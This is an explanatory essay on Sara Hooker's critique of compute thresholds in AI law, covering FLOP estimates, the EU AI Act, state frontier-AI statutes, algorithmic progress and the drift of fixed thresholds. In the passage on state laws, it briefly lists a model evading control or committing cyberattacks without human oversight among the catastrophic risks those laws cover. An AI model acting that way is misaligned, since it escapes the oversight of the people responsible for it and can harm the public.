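# Sara Hooker's critique of training-compute thresholds in AI regulation

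## What are compute thresholds, and what does Hooker say is wrong with them?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a developer training an AI model takes on extra legal duties, such as reporting to a government or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The United States adopted one in 2023 and the European Union in 2024, both to identify the most powerful models. In July 2024 Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then headed the research lab Cohere For AI, criticized the practice in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the amount of computation used to train a model is a poor and unstable guide to the harm it can do, and that laws based on it will probably miss the risks they are meant to address.

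### Counting operations

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numerical values inside it, until it predicts its training data well. This is done through arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. The usual unit of this arithmetic is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers with decimals. Training compute is the total number of these operations performed during training.

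The laws count the total number of operations, or FLOP. This is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, a measure of hardware speed that chip makers abbreviate in almost the same way. A cluster of chips that sustains 10^18 operations per second reaches 10^25 operations after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Reaching 10^26 would take the same cluster more than three years, or the developer could buy ten times as many chips and finish in 116 days. The total is the same either way, which is much of its appeal to lawmakers. Hooker grants that because the count does not depend on the hardware, a regulator can use it to compare developers with quite different machines, and that cloud providers might be able to infer it from their own records.

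Nobody has to log every operation to get a usable figure. For the kind of neural network behind most language models, a standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 has a simple origin. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct each parameter afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes four more.

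Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers by six gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is nearly four times the EU line of 10^25 and well under half the American line of 10^26. To cross the American line with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. Training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model, so a model with 70 billion parameters can also cross the EU line if its developer trains it on about 24 trillion tokens.

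### The lines in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers whose models crossed either threshold had to report to the federal government, but the order did not forbid anyone to train or release a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended both thresholds.

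The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold and attaches more obligations to it. Under *Article 51*, published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, if a general-purpose model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, the law presumes that it has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as a model with systemic risk. Systemic risk means a risk specific to the most capable models and large enough to affect the EU market, public health or safety. The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

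The Commission has the power to change the figure. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but that the Commission had not committed to one. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus amendments, still has 10^25. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

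In the United States, the order's compute threshold remained in use in state law after the order itself ended. By October 2026, three states (California, New York and Illinois) had enacted laws on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models of the day, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use nearly the same words to define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

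All three states also set a revenue threshold. The heavier duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", a company that together with its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a startup with a vast training budget and little income avoids them. In California, a smaller company over the compute threshold must still publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model and report any critical safety incident within 15 days. A company over both thresholds must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risk.

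California's law is the only one of the three already in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's takes effect the same day, but its most burdensome duties, including a yearly audit by an independent third party, don't begin until 2028, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The amended New York definition does not contain the further condition of $100 million in compute costs that Levi and colleagues attribute to the state.

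| Law | Line, in operations | Revenue condition | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 (10^23 for biological sequence models) | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | In force, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Starts 1 January 2027 |
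| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Starts 1 January 2027, framework and audits from 2028 |

These thresholds are all based on how a developer made the model, not on how much computation people spend using it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) calls this approach "a governance of training". Hooker had objected to much the same thing two years earlier.

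### The essay

Hooker posted the essay on 8 July 2024 and a revised version on 30 July. The executive order was then eight months old, the EU's Act was about to enter into force, and California was debating an earlier frontier-AI bill, which the governor vetoed that September. Hooker also criticized the "responsible scaling" policies that Anthropic and OpenAI had written for themselves, which she saw as equating scale with danger in the same way.

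Hooker had a stake in how model developers are regulated, because Cohere, the company behind her lab, builds and sells language models. Some of her examples of small models that beat much larger ones are Cohere's own, from its Command R and Aya families. But her proposals are hard to read as an attempt to avoid regulation. She wanted a threshold that changes with the field and covers the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year, as ranked by an index of several measures. That would have put models already on the market under scrutiny when the general US threshold covered none of them.

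Hooker also took the draft to people who disagreed with her. She writes that she sought out the strongest counterarguments and invited colleagues with varied views on thresholds to comment, though she does not identify the critics among them. In the acknowledgments she thanks Yoshua Bengio, Helen Toner, Gary Marcus, Markus Anderljung and Lennart Heim, among many others, which does not imply that they endorse her argument. Heim, a researcher on compute governance, defends thresholds as a first filter.

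Hooker starts from the premise that governing a risk requires estimating how large it is and where it comes from, then settling on a proportionate response. She illustrates failure at the first step with the Black Death, when people did not know that rats were carrying the disease, and failure at the second with the Great Fire of London, when the authorities knew the danger well but hesitated. For AI, she asks whether compute, measured in FLOP, is a meaningful measure of a model's risk, and whether a fixed threshold is an effective response to that risk.

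Hooker argues that compute thresholds, "as currently implemented", are shortsighted and will probably not reduce the risks they are meant to address. She accepts that scale makes certain harms worse, and she expects systems to keep growing, at least in the short term. She objects to using a single fixed number, on its own, to decide which models deserve a closer look, but leaves room for compute as one part of a better measure.

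The essay sets out five numbered findings:

1. The relationship between compute and risk is changing quickly, because better data, better methods and extra computation at the time of use make small models more capable without adding much to their training count.
2. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a given line is in the right place.
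3. FLOP needs a much tighter legal specification, since the existing rules leave open how to count and developers could exploit the gaps.
4. Governments should be open about which risks worry them and where they are spending their limited staff and money.
5. A fixed number applied to a fast-changing field is likely to fail, and regulators should replace it with a moving line and an index of several measures.

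The findings are partly independent of each other. A legislature could fix the rules for counting compute with careful drafting, but the objection that the count predicts little would remain. The demand for openness about risks would apply to any threshold, including one based on tests of what a model can do.

### The charge that nobody justified the numbers

Throughout the essay, Hooker objects that the choice of 10^26 or 10^25, rather than some other number, "has not been justified in any of the policies" that use such a threshold. By justification she means evidence about which risk appears, or grows sharply, at about that amount of compute, and ideally a scientific consensus on it. She wants governments to invite technical reports from a range of experts before they adopt a threshold.

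The harms researchers had already tied to scale do not supply that evidence. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text. They also memorize more rare items from their training data, which raises the chance that they leak private information. But both effects appear in models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations, so if lawmakers had these harms in mind, they set the thresholds much too high.

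Hooker also objects that the thresholds cover few or no deployed models. When she wrote, no deployed model met the general criterion in the executive order, and she expected the EU's lower threshold to affect only a handful. Llama 3.1 405B, released between the two versions of her paper, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which was still below the US threshold. She concluded that the thresholds were precautionary policy, based on a belief that future amounts of compute would bring new and unforeseen dangers, and that the models people were using went without the extra scrutiny. This objection has become dated because the thresholds are fixed while the field keeps growing. By April 2026, Bertuzzi was reporting that tens of models would pass the EU threshold within months.

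A precautionary rule can reasonably cover no existing models when it takes effect, because a government that wants warning of the next generation will set its threshold above the current one. Hooker's objection is narrower and concerns how the threshold is justified. She accepts precaution in climate and public-health policy, where she says governments weigh the scientific evidence first. She asks governments to do the same for AI by naming the future risk and explaining why the chosen number of operations should identify models that pose it.

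Her best concrete example is the order's separate threshold for biological models. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the 10^23 threshold by a factor of six, and many other biological models came within a factor of ten of it. Yet these models did not appear to present a decidedly different risk from earlier ones. If the threshold was meant to mark where danger rises, it seemed to be in the wrong place, and the policy gave outsiders no way to argue for a better one.

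The later state laws partly address Hooker's criticism by being much more explicit about the dangers they cover. California's act covers incidents that could each kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, in which a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. New York and Illinois use the same list. But in the California act's findings, the legislature gives no reason why these dangers should begin at 10^26 operations. It refers to tracking the frontier without burdening the smaller companies behind it, and concedes that those companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future.

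The closest thing to a rationale for the threshold appears in a California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the bill, which quotes a supporting statement that companies training models at 10^26 operations spend hundreds of millions of dollars to do it. This is a sensible reason to set a high threshold, since such companies can afford to comply. But a sceptic like Hooker would still ask how the number relates to weapons or cyberattacks.

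Hooker thinks the executive order's initial thresholds probably shaped the debate in Europe. She cites the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian on their "signaling power" and warns that policy, once introduced, is often hard to change. Three states have since written the order's 10^26 threshold into law, all after the order was revoked. California's act also requires the officials who review its definitions each year to take account of similar thresholds in federal law and international standards, so a threshold can gain authority simply because other governments already use it.

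## How well does training compute predict what a model can do?

A threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations is useful only if the models above it are generally more capable than the models below it. Hooker accepts that developers have steadily improved models for a decade by using more compute, and calls size "the most de-risked tool we have". But she objects that the amount of capability developers get from each operation keeps changing.

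### How developers get more from less compute

A developer who can discard half the training text without harming the model also halves the computation needed for training. Hooker cites many studies on removing duplicates, pruning unhelpful examples and prioritizing the most useful ones. Researchers disagree on how much this saves. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 comparison whose creators claimed a tenfold efficiency gain for their own new dataset, while most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), suspects that better data explains much of what researchers had attributed to better algorithms.

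Post-training adds ability with far fewer operations than pre-training takes. Developers teach a model to follow instructions by showing it examples, then adjust it to human preferences. Post-training can also make a model safer, but Hooker points out that a threshold applies equally to two models with the same operation count, even if only one has had safety training.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho describes, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. The student benefits from the teacher's training run, but an estimate of training compute based on the student's own parameters and tokens excludes that run.

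A new architecture can change the relationship between training compute and capability more abruptly. Hooker argues that predictions based on the systems of the 2000s would have failed after 2012, when deep convolutional networks took over image recognition. She expects another such change because she thinks today's networks are too inefficient to be the final design. They are trained to minimize average error, so they learn common patterns early and use most of any extra capacity to learn rare ones.

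Gundlach and colleagues measured how much compute was saved by the last big change of this kind in language modelling, from LSTMs (an older design that reads text one word at a time) to the Transformer. They trained small versions of both at a range of sizes. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy error level, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the amounts of compute used in 2023, the saving grows to a factor of 352. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest experiments used several orders of magnitude less compute.

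If the result holds, it only partly supports Hooker. A change of architecture can make any earlier calibration of a threshold inaccurate, but this one helped large training runs much more than small ones, so it would have widened the gap between them.

### Small models against large ones

Hooker's main evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available language models. She tracked the best daily score among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. That score rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. Over the same period, more and more large models scored below the best small one. She notes that Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters.

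These are comparisons of size, and the laws count operations. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six gives a rather different picture:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 |
| Llama-3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| BLOOM 176B | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Llama 13B (2023) | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10^22 |

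The Falcon case supports Hooker. Llama-3 8B beat it with about a fifth of the operations.

The comparison with BLOOM doesn't clearly show that training compute is a poor predictor of what a model can do. Llama-3 8B is much smaller than BLOOM, but training it took nearly twice as many operations because Meta used about forty times as much text. Aya 23 8B is about the same size as Llama-3 8B, and would have passed BLOOM's total if it was trained on more than about 8 trillion tokens. A small model that outperforms a larger one after a longer training run shows that parameter count is a poor measure of compute, which defenders of compute thresholds can accept.

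The leaderboard trend has the same problem, because it limits parameters rather than compute. Llama-3 8B is smaller than the 13-billion-parameter Llama of 2023 but took about nine times as many operations to train. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology has described this as a general pattern, in which models were getting smaller while developers trained them for longer. Some of the rise from 38.59% to 77.15% therefore came from more training compute. Every model in the table also falls below the EU line, so none of these comparisons involves models near a legal threshold.

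### How long a tenfold saving takes

A better test is to measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability falls. Researchers call this decline algorithmic progress, although it usually includes the effect of better data. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, it takes 12 / log10(r) months to fall tenfold.

The best-known older estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study of 231 models by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a tenfold reduction takes about 27 months. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a slower rate of improvement, 2.1 times a year between 2012 and 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 times a year, based on the falling price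 of using open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

Other recent estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and estimated a rate of about 6 times a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Anson Ho's personal best guess, which includes post-training, is 10 times, and he would not be surprised by anything from 2 to 50. The highest of these estimates is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which considers only the model that reached each capability level with the least training compute.

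| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 37 months |
| Epoch AI, older study | 2.8 times | 27 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, Anson Ho's best guess | 10 times | 12 months |
| MIRI | 60 times | 7 months |

These estimates vary widely because the data are poor. Developers often keep training compute secret, benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, and Ho warns that changing the statistical assumptions can shift some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Still, by most of these estimates, the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold in one to three years. The American threshold of 10^26 operations is ten times the European threshold of 10^25, so at that rate a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would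 take 10^25 sometime between late 2027 and the end of 2029.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models is growing about fivefold a year. Small, efficient models can therefore catch up with older leading models while the newest ones pull further ahead. This makes algorithmic progress less of a problem for a threshold meant to identify this year's most capable models than for one meant to mark a fixed level of danger.

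### Computation at the time of use

All of these savings affect how a developer trains the model, but inference-time compute is used only after training is over. A user can have a model generate many answers and keep the best, or write out its reasoning before it answers. The model can also search outside documents or read an entire book along with the question. Hooker worries that combining long inputs with sensitive biological data could make a model more dangerous without any additional training compute.

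In 2024 the standard estimate of how much such enhancements help was from Davidson and colleagues (2023). They found that a model without the enhancement would typically need 5 to 20 times the training compute to do as well as it did with it. Hooker presents this as a gain in performance, which makes it sound larger than it is, because ten times the compute does not make a model ten times better. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) ran a regression on 809 language models and found that ten times the compute would lift a model from 50% to about 69% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

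Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, cited the same range of 5 to 20 but were not very concerned by it. Post-training usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. They recommended that regulators count only pre-training compute and perhaps leave a tenfold safety margin for future enhancements. They thought it unlikely that enhancements would let a model "leapfrog" others with orders of magnitude more pre-training compute, partly because some enhancements work better on larger models. If all models improve together, compute would still predict which ones are more capable.

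That was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, but the evidence changed within months. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a long chain of steps before answering. Developers train such reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, often ones whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimated that GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, would have needed on the order of ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1 on three science and mathematics tests. That is within the older range, but it would have used up Heim and Koessler's whole safety margin at once.

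Ho and colleagues found that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that frontier models' scores on Epoch's capability index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from about 8 before.

The clearest case is that of two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-5 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 used less training compute because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to a September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Yet GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 2.65 on the scale built by Ho and colleagues, while GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. Even o1-mini, a small reasoning model, scores slightly higher than GPT-4.5.

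The same paper fits a line relating capability to the logarithm of training compute, with a slope of 0.168. On that line, a gap of 0.56 corresponds to a factor of e^(0.56/0.168), so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 28 times its training compute to match GPT-5, which used less. The estimate is rough, since the slopes for individual model families give factors from 16 to 106. GPT-5 also had the benefit of six more months of progress in data and methods, but a jump this large still looks much like leapfrogging.

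Hooker was right about this earlier than most, though the techniques she gave as examples were modest compared with what followed. It does weaken compute thresholds, but only partly, because reinforcement learning is still training and the American state laws include it in their totals. Epoch AI's analysts also expected GPT-6 to go back to using more training compute than its predecessors. But no training total can include the extra compute used when a user lets a model think for longer.

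### What scaling laws can forecast

Supporters of thresholds often appeal to scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its compute. A common form is

L = E + a × C^(−b)

where L is the model's average error in predicting text, C is training compute, E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and a and b come from fitting the curve to real training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found b to be about 0.093 for small modern Transformers. Ten times the compute then multiplies the removable part of the error by 10^(−0.093), or 0.81, which is a cut of about a fifth.

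Hooker objects that the formula predicts only how well a model will guess the next word, while policymakers want to know when it will be able to help with a cyberattack. Even if the formula's predictions are perfect, they may not show when that ability will emerge. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. At 80% reliability per step, it succeeds about 11% of the time, and at 95%, about 60%. Steady progress on each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability when someone scores the whole task. Heim and Koessler make a similar point, and add that it is hard to find a smoother measure that would give advance warning.

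She also doubts that scaling laws are fitted reliably. Each data point is a trained model and training is expensive, so many published laws rest on fewer than 100 points. Small errors grow when researchers extend a curve across several orders of magnitude, as they must to make the long-range forecasts legislators need. A well-known correction supports her doubts. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most additional compute into larger models. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues showed that training data should grow as fast as model size. Later work traced the mistake partly to the small models in the original experiments. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that following the old advice would have wasted nearly three quarters of the compute at 2023 budgets.

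Hooker accepts that some abilities are predictable. She notes that code generation has followed a fairly regular curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have been erratic. A forecast for one task over a short range of compute is much easier to get right, so she wants governments to specify the range they care about.

General ability now looks more predictable from training compute than Hooker's essay suggests. On the combined scale of Ho and colleagues, capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute, and a model's single score is a fairly good predictor of its results on most well-covered benchmarks. A model can still be better or worse at a particular skill than its overall score implies. Claude models did better than expected at coding and worse on a test involving images. In September 2026, Epoch AI's index ranked GPT-6 Astra first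 overall and in mathematics, but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Hooker's argument about prediction has held up best for particular skills, which matter because the dangers named in the state laws depend on them.

### How much of the difference between models is compute?

Hooker extends her case against scale in a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, which repeats the Falcon and BLOOM comparisons and again calls the link between compute and performance uncertain and fast-changing. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, takes from the essay the point that AI labs are adding classical symbolic tools to their systems. Repeating the BLOOM comparison does not strengthen it. The study by Mertens and colleagues is a more systematic test because it uses estimated training compute throughout and covers models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

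Compute explained only 32% of the variation in MMLU-Pro scores across all 809 models, and 45% among models from the major developers. Much of the rest came from differences between companies and from unexplained differences between individual models. Even within one company, after allowing for release date, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. At that ratio, a model trained with 2.4 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU threshold, could match one trained with 10^26. On a test of difficult mathematics the ratio was 186, perhaps because some developers had focused on mathematics.

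By contrast, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the performance of frontier models to compute, which grew by a factor of almost 5,000 over the period. A 41-fold variation in efficiency matters much less next to a difference that large. Compute was therefore a decent way to identify the few most capable models at a given time, but a poor way to rank the hundreds below them.

The 80 to 90% figure, however, describes only the frontier of conventional pre-training, at a time when the leading developers were moving beyond it. The researchers estimated compute from parameters and tokens, which leaves out the compute a model uses when it runs. Their best model for the final period is GPT-4.5, although Ho and colleagues rate o1, which came out earlier, as more capable. Nobody has yet produced an equivalent figure for reasoning models because, according to Ho, developers publish too little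 about how much compute they use for post-training.

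## Can a fixed number of operations be measured and kept up to date?

Even if training compute predicted danger well, a regulator would still need a counting method that different developers apply in the same way and a threshold that stays appropriate as the field grows. Hooker doubted that governments had either. The European Commission has since addressed much of her criticism about counting, but keeping the threshold up to date is still a problem.

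### What goes into the count

When Hooker wrote, neither the executive order nor the EU's AI Act specified how to count FLOP in several situations that were already common. Developers train a model in stages and often publish it between stages, so another company can continue the training, and it was unclear whose operations belonged in the total. Many leading models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Some products use an ensemble, which combines the results of separately trained models, or a chain, in which one model's output becomes the next one's input. Developers also increasingly do arithmetic at low precision, using numbers with fewer bits. Finally, a count could mean the operations that chips can perform in theory or the ones they actually performed.

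Hooker's lab treated these mostly as drafting problems. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), Cohere's short guide for policymakers, called the question of combined models "not an insurmountable issue" and asked for more specific rules.

The AI Act did offer some guidance in Recital 111, part of its explanatory preamble. The total includes compute used for work meant to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under the European Commission's more detailed *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a separate reward model, which grades answers during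 reinforcement learning, do not count. The original training of a teacher model in distillation does not count either, which leaves that gap open.

| Gap Hooker found | EU rule since July 2025 | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Training split between developers | A company that modifies a model becomes its provider if it uses more than a third of the original compute | Smaller modifications that add a lot of ability |
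| Mixtures of experts | No specific rule, but the general formula counts operations performed | Little |
| Ensembles | Add the compute behind any weights the developer merges | Separate models that only pool their answers |
| Systems of several models | None | Whether to add the models together |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Count every operation equally, whatever its floating-point precision | Integer operations, which the rule does not mention |
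| Theoretical or measured operations | Multiply peak speed by actual utilisation | Little |

The last row is easiest to see with numbers. The Commission's formula for estimating compute from hardware is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that peak it achieves. Suppose a developer runs 4,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, for 60 days. At their theoretical peak they would perform 2.1 × 10^25 operations, twice the EU threshold. At 40% utilisation they perform 8.3 × 10^24, which is below it. The Commission uses the lower figure, but it also allows an error of 30%, so the true total in this case could be about 1.1 × 10^25.

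The choice of method matters much more for mixtures of experts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Counting all the parameters gives 6.0 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold, while counting only the active ones gives 3.3 × 10^24, which is below it. Hooker recommends including the compute for every expert, because the final performance depends on all of them. The smaller figure already includes it, since each expert trains on some of the tokens and the total counts those operations. Epoch AI also counts only the active experts, and the Commission's general formula, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, gives the same result.

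A compute threshold is harder to apply when training is split between companies. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) report that post-training took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, or a quarter of the amount used in pre-training. If a different company had done the post-training, it would have added most of the model's reasoning ability without reaching the Commission's threshold of one-third of the original model's training compute. The Commission treats that fraction as indicative and concedes that few modifications reach it today.

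The rules still don't cover systems of several models. Five models trained with 4 × 10^24 operations each add up to 2 × 10^25, yet none crosses the EU threshold alone. Cohere points out that adding them together could also mislead, because the sum may be out of proportion to the risk. This is a disagreement about what the law should regulate. Hooker thinks much of the risk comes from how models interact with each other and with tools, and better counting of a single model's training won't capture that.

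Counting every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision, is easy to apply. But Hooker objects that less precise operations usually contribute less to performance, so two models with the same total may not be comparable.

For a single model, though, measurement error is now fairly small. Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and parameter-based estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they grow by that factor in two and a half months. The Commission's guidelines are not binding and apply only to the EU's Act, but they show that a government can define FLOP well enough for a threshold meant to separate models by orders of magnitude.

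### One line for many kinds of model

Even when compute is counted clearly, a single threshold can treat different types of model unfairly. Hooker notes that biological and code models usually need less compute than general language models, while a model that covers many languages needs more because the languages share its limited capacity. The threshold can therefore burden a developer for serving more people and fail to cover a specialised model.

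The executive order set a lower threshold for biological models to try to deal with this. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded that threshold sixfold. Its developers trained its 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which works out to 6 × 10^23 operations. Hooker judges that it was no riskier than earlier models, but she cites no safety tests to support this. The order also required only reporting, which is reasonable while the risk is unknown.

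Hooker's objection to the definition is stronger. The lower threshold applied to models trained primarily on biological sequences. It probably would not have covered Galactica-120B, which can work with such sequences but was trained mostly on other data. The government was worried about what models could do with biology, but it classified them by the makeup of their training data.

### Does the shape of the distribution matter?

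Hooker also makes a statistical argument against fixed thresholds. She says they work well for quantities that follow a bell curve and hardly change, such as birth weight. Hospitals can give extra care to babies below a fixed weight because next year's babies will weigh about the same as this year's. But the distribution of training compute shifts quickly and is heavily skewed, with many models that use little and a few that use vastly more. She concludes that lawmakers are likely to set a fixed threshold in the wrong place.

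The argument about skew is weak. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites the EU's Digital Services Act as an example of a threshold based on impact. The Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Platform sizes are extremely skewed too. The threshold remains meaningful because it represents about a tenth of the EU's population, which changes slowly, and the Act provides for an adjustment if the population changes by 5%. The user count also measures reach directly, whereas training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do.

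Hooker cites the blood alcohol limit for drivers as one example of a successful fixed threshold. Blood alcohol levels are also skewed, since most drivers have drunk nothing. The limit lasts because a given amount of alcohol impairs people about as much as it did decades ago.

Hooker is right that a compute threshold for AI will need changing often, because the amount of compute used in training grows so quickly. This would be true even if compute followed a bell curve, since its stability matters more than the shape of its distribution. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs become ten times larger in about 17 months. Lawmakers have had to change a fixed threshold even in banking, which grows much more slowly. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 subjected American banks with $50 billion in assets to stricter supervision, and in 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion.

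### Two drifts in opposite directions

A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two ways. It covers more models each year as developers use more compute for training, including models that are no longer close to the most advanced. Better methods also make the models below the threshold more capable.

Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how quickly the number of models covered will grow. They projected the total compute that developers will spend on training, then divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. Their median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26.

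| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The American threshold would change the most. In April 2025, roughly one in fifteen of the models above the EU threshold also exceeded the American one, and by the end of 2028 about half would. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would pass the EU threshold within months, which is consistent with steep growth but too imprecise to test the forecast. The forecast also assumes that developers will keep dividing compute among models much as before, which is uncertain now that they put more of it into post-training. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so even the starting counts are partly estimates.

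Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. It covers a nearly constant 14 to 16 models a year. This would solve the problem of growing coverage, but it would worsen the problem of models that fall below the threshold, because the threshold rises while the compute needed for any given ability falls.

No single adjustment can correct both drifts. A regulator that wants to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability has to lower the number over time, and one that wants to examine only the most advanced models has to raise it. Erben and colleagues identify the same conflict and favor raising the number. They recommend a threshold of 10^26 for the EU, reviewed twice a year, because 10^25 would include older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Lennart Heim, a leading defender of compute thresholds, is one of the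 co-authors, so he and Hooker agree that the number has to change.

The laws did anticipate that their thresholds would need updating. The figures in Executive Order 14110 applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined technical conditions for reporting, which the secretary was then supposed to update regularly. President Trump revoked the order with the figures unchanged. The European Commission can change the EU figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and can also add benchmarks to keep the test in line with the state of the art. Hooker's term "hard-coded" therefore describes the numbers more accurately than it describes the laws, although the power to update has made little practical difference so far.

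### Ranking models instead

Hooker would replace the fixed number with a yearly ranking that identifies the top 5 to 10 percent of models on a risk index, which would give regulators a predictable amount of work each year. They would compare only models of the same type, such as biological models with other biological models. The index could include tests for the specific dangers that worry governments, the general quality of a model's answers and perhaps its compute.

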